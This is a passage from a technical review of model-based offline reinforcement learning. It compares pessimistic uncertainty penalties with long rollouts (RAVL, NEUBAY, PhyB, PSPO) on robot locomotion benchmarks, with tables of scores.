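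| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 254.5 | 229.3 | 255.7 | 263.0 |
| Hopper | 323.1 | 94.8 | 303.8 | 309.9 |
| Walker2d | 292.8 | 22.8 | 284.8 | 291.1 |
| Total | 870.4 | 346.9 | 844.3 | 864.0 |

Using perfect dynamics made the penalty method fail on all three walker2d datasets and two of the three hopper datasets, but made little difference on two of the half-cheetah datasets.

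Sims and colleagues also checked whether false rewards in the learned model could explain the inflated values. Without a penalty, Q-values on walker2d's medium-expert data grew past 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the average reward was 3.96 in both the learned model and the real simulator.

A smaller experiment tested the cause directly. An agent learned to move around a plane in a 30-step task, training on 10-step rollouts of the exact dynamics. Its performance rose, then collapsed as the policy moved it toward edge-of-reach states regardless of reward. Inserting the correct values at those states alone, which made up 0.4 per cent of training states, solved the problem completely.

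Correct values are not available in practice, so RAVL takes the minimum over an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and adds EDAC's diversity penalty. In EDAC, the minimum penalises actions unlike the recorded ones, but RAVL's critics learn mostly from the policy's own simulated actions, so the minimum mainly penalises states at the ends of rollouts. Going from 2 critics to 100 lengthened training by about 1 per cent, far less than in the timings by Nikulin and colleagues, which may be because the rest of the model-based procedure takes up most of the training time here.

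Penalties for model uncertainty may have worked in earlier studies partly because uncertain predictions often lie near the ends of rollouts. The penalty from Yu and colleagues correlated modestly with the variance of RAVL's critics, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. Model errors can still matter. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues got better results when they kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside the critics.

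They did not test a density model. A VAE trained on the recorded states would still flag cell 7 even with a perfect dynamics model, because its score doesn't depend on that model. It would also flag cells 5 and 6, even though the rollouts train their values. A density model of the states from which the critics have learned would fit the problem better, but it would need retraining as the policy and its rollouts changed.

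### Longer rollouts as an alternative

Later work accepts the diagnosis but proposes longer rollouts instead of pessimistic values. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start from the target for a rollout of H steps:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H).

In an H-step rollout, an error in the final Q-value is multiplied by γᴴ when it is carried back to the starting value. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. A long rollout therefore replaces most of the dubious value estimate with simulated rewards. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which short rollouts accumulate bias from repeated bootstrapping, while long ones require many successive model predictions.

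Simulated rewards are useful only while the rollout stays close to what would happen in the real environment. An agent that relies on long rollouts needs a signal for when to stop trusting them, and disagreement between models is the usual candidate.

### Misleading agreement in latent world models

Berger and colleagues tested that signal in the type of world model that DreamerV2 uses. This type of model is trained by maximising an ELBO, so it is closely related to a VAE.

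Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps per task, and fitted five extra networks to predict the next latent state. From each run, they chose the ten starting states where the networks' predictions disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most, then simulated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. An added decoder converted the latent states into body positions. They then replayed the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far the two sets of positions diverged.

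The position error grew during the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low in the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same level. It was therefore a reasonable guide to whether a single prediction was unfamiliar, but a poor guide to how far the whole rollout had drifted.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions pull the latent state towards regions with plenty of training data. Suppose the real state stays at 4, while the model starts at 4 and halves the state at each step. Suppose also that disagreement equals the simulated state's distance from 0, where the data are dense. After three steps, the simulated state is 0.5, so disagreement has fallen from 4 to 0.5 while the error has grown from 0 to 3.5. A density score for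 the simulated state would also fail to detect the error, because the state is familiar even though the actions would not have produced it.

The effect also made the agent too optimistic. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the predicted rewards were consistently higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. Trained agents spend much of their time earning high rewards, so familiar regions may also tend to be rewarding.

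The explanation is less certain than the measurements of position and reward. Berger and colleagues inferred the attractor from two-dimensional projections of the latent states, an analysis they call qualitative. They suspect that VAE-based dynamics cause the attractor and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it. When the model received a new image at every step, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved. The problem therefore affects long simulations more than the monitoring of a real robot.

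Models that predict positions and speeds directly behaved differently. In a comparison on half-cheetah, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. For a model of the same robot trained on medium-expert data, Ni and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and accumulated error. With such models, disagreement can signal when to stop a rollout.

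### The case against penalties

Penalties have another drawback if the agent can learn from its mistakes after deployment. Suppose the agent in the three-action example makes 100 choices and remembers the results. It tries C once, gets 0, then switches to B and collects 990 in total, whereas a cautious agent that always chooses A collects 600. If B also gave 0, the exploring agent would switch to A after two choices and still collect 588.

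Ni and colleagues make this argument with a two-armed slot machine. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. The members of an ensemble trained on these data disagree roughly ten times as much about the other arm, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the agent ignore that arm forever. Without a penalty, the agent trains on many plausible versions of the machine and learns to test the unknown arm before settling on either arm. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent if the unknown arm is bad and much better if it is good.

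A pessimistic agent generally maximises its return in the worst plausible environment, while this agent maximises its average return over all plausible environments. This agent needs a memory because it uses its early results to infer which environment it is in.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the idea to robots:

1. Train 100 dynamics models, with layer normalisation to keep their predictions from growing without limit.
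2. Start each rollout from a recorded history and use one randomly chosen model throughout.
3. Continue until the episode ends or the models disagree more than they do on any recorded pair.
4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of recorded and simulated data, without subtracting a penalty.

NEUBAY therefore still uses ensemble disagreement, but to end rollouts rather than to lower rewards. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues made rollouts stop earlier by lowering the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement on recorded pairs, the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5 and values were severely overestimated. This supports their claim that long rollouts limit overestimation, as penalties do in other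 methods.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of these leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The best penalised method had a higher average score than NEUBAY in all four groups of tasks, including D4RL locomotion (83.6 against 80.1) and the mazes (64.9 against 28.8).

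Comparing whole algorithms doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. The table gives average scores, excluding hand and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. NeoRL is a locomotion benchmark with narrower data than D4RL's.

| Tasks | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
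| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Hand manipulation (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties hurt performance in every group, while light ones made no difference on D4RL locomotion. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned two other settings for that version on each dataset, using returns in the real environment.

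The experiments are weaker evidence for the argument about learning after deployment. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY scored 75.8 without memory, not far below the full version's 80.1. On NeoRL, the version without memory scored slightly higher, 66.8 to 64.7. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where it raised the score from 1.3 to 43.2. On most of the running and hopping tasks, the gain from dropping penalties therefore probably comes more from long rollouts than from testing uncertain actions.

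### Where pessimism still did better

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY greatly improved its score on some datasets. The score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper's medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper's random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of a pen-turning task. Each gain needed a different penalty weight. The result on random data goes against the slot-machine argument that penalties do most harm when the data are poor.

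Long rollouts and penalties can also work together. ADM-v2, a method from Ni and colleagues, simulates whole 1,000-step episodes and still penalises uncertainty. Long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could worsen its performance when the penalty was light.

A milder form of pessimism may avoid some of the harm. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes PhyB, which draws ten dynamics models from a larger pool, keeps the five that predict the lowest next values, and averages those values with more weight on the lower ones. A model that predicts a value q gets a weight proportional to exp(−q/λ). Suppose four models predict 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the algorithm keeps the lowest two. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted average is 4.27, which lies between the minimum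 of 4 and the unweighted average of all four, 6.5.

On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets that both studies used, PhyB averages 81.7 and NEUBAY 80.1. Without the hopper medium dataset, where PhyB scored 109.4 and NEUBAY 54.2, NEUBAY would have the higher average. However, PhyB used the same settings on every dataset, while NEUBAY's were tuned for each one, so the small difference in averages understates PhyB's practical advantage.

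Lin and colleagues suggest that low-quality data call for more pessimism, the opposite of what the slot machine example implies. Their results on random data are mixed. Lowering λ from 0.33 to 0.2, which makes PhyB more pessimistic, raised the half-cheetah score by 3 per cent, left hopper's almost unchanged and lowered walker2d's by 5 per cent. On medium-expert data, less pessimism was better for all three robots. Averaging over all the models in a set of five scored 7 to 10 points higher than keeping the lowest five of twelve.

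Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, argue that uncertainty penalties prevent an agent from using unfamiliar pairs that obey the same dynamics as the data, such as the push of 1.5. Their method, PSPO, has no uncertainty penalty, but it still penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. It simulates transitions with randomly chosen models and gives more weight to models whose predictions fit the current value estimates. This weighting could reinforce a mistake. In the three-action example, a model that wrongly predicts a value of 11 for C would gain weight because it matches the agent's estimate exactly.

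Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the case against penalties to agents that keep learning after deployment. They regard unfamiliar actions as unresolved rather than bad, and warn that an agent trained to avoid them may struggle to discover later that some are useful. The best actions may also change if the environment changes after the data are collected. Their position paper doesn't test these claims with new experiments.

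The argument holds only if the agent can recover from a failed trial, and the NEUBAY paper suggests restoring penalties where safety is critical. If choosing C ended the episode, an agent whose models did not include that possibility would try C first and collect 0, while the cautious agent would still collect 600.
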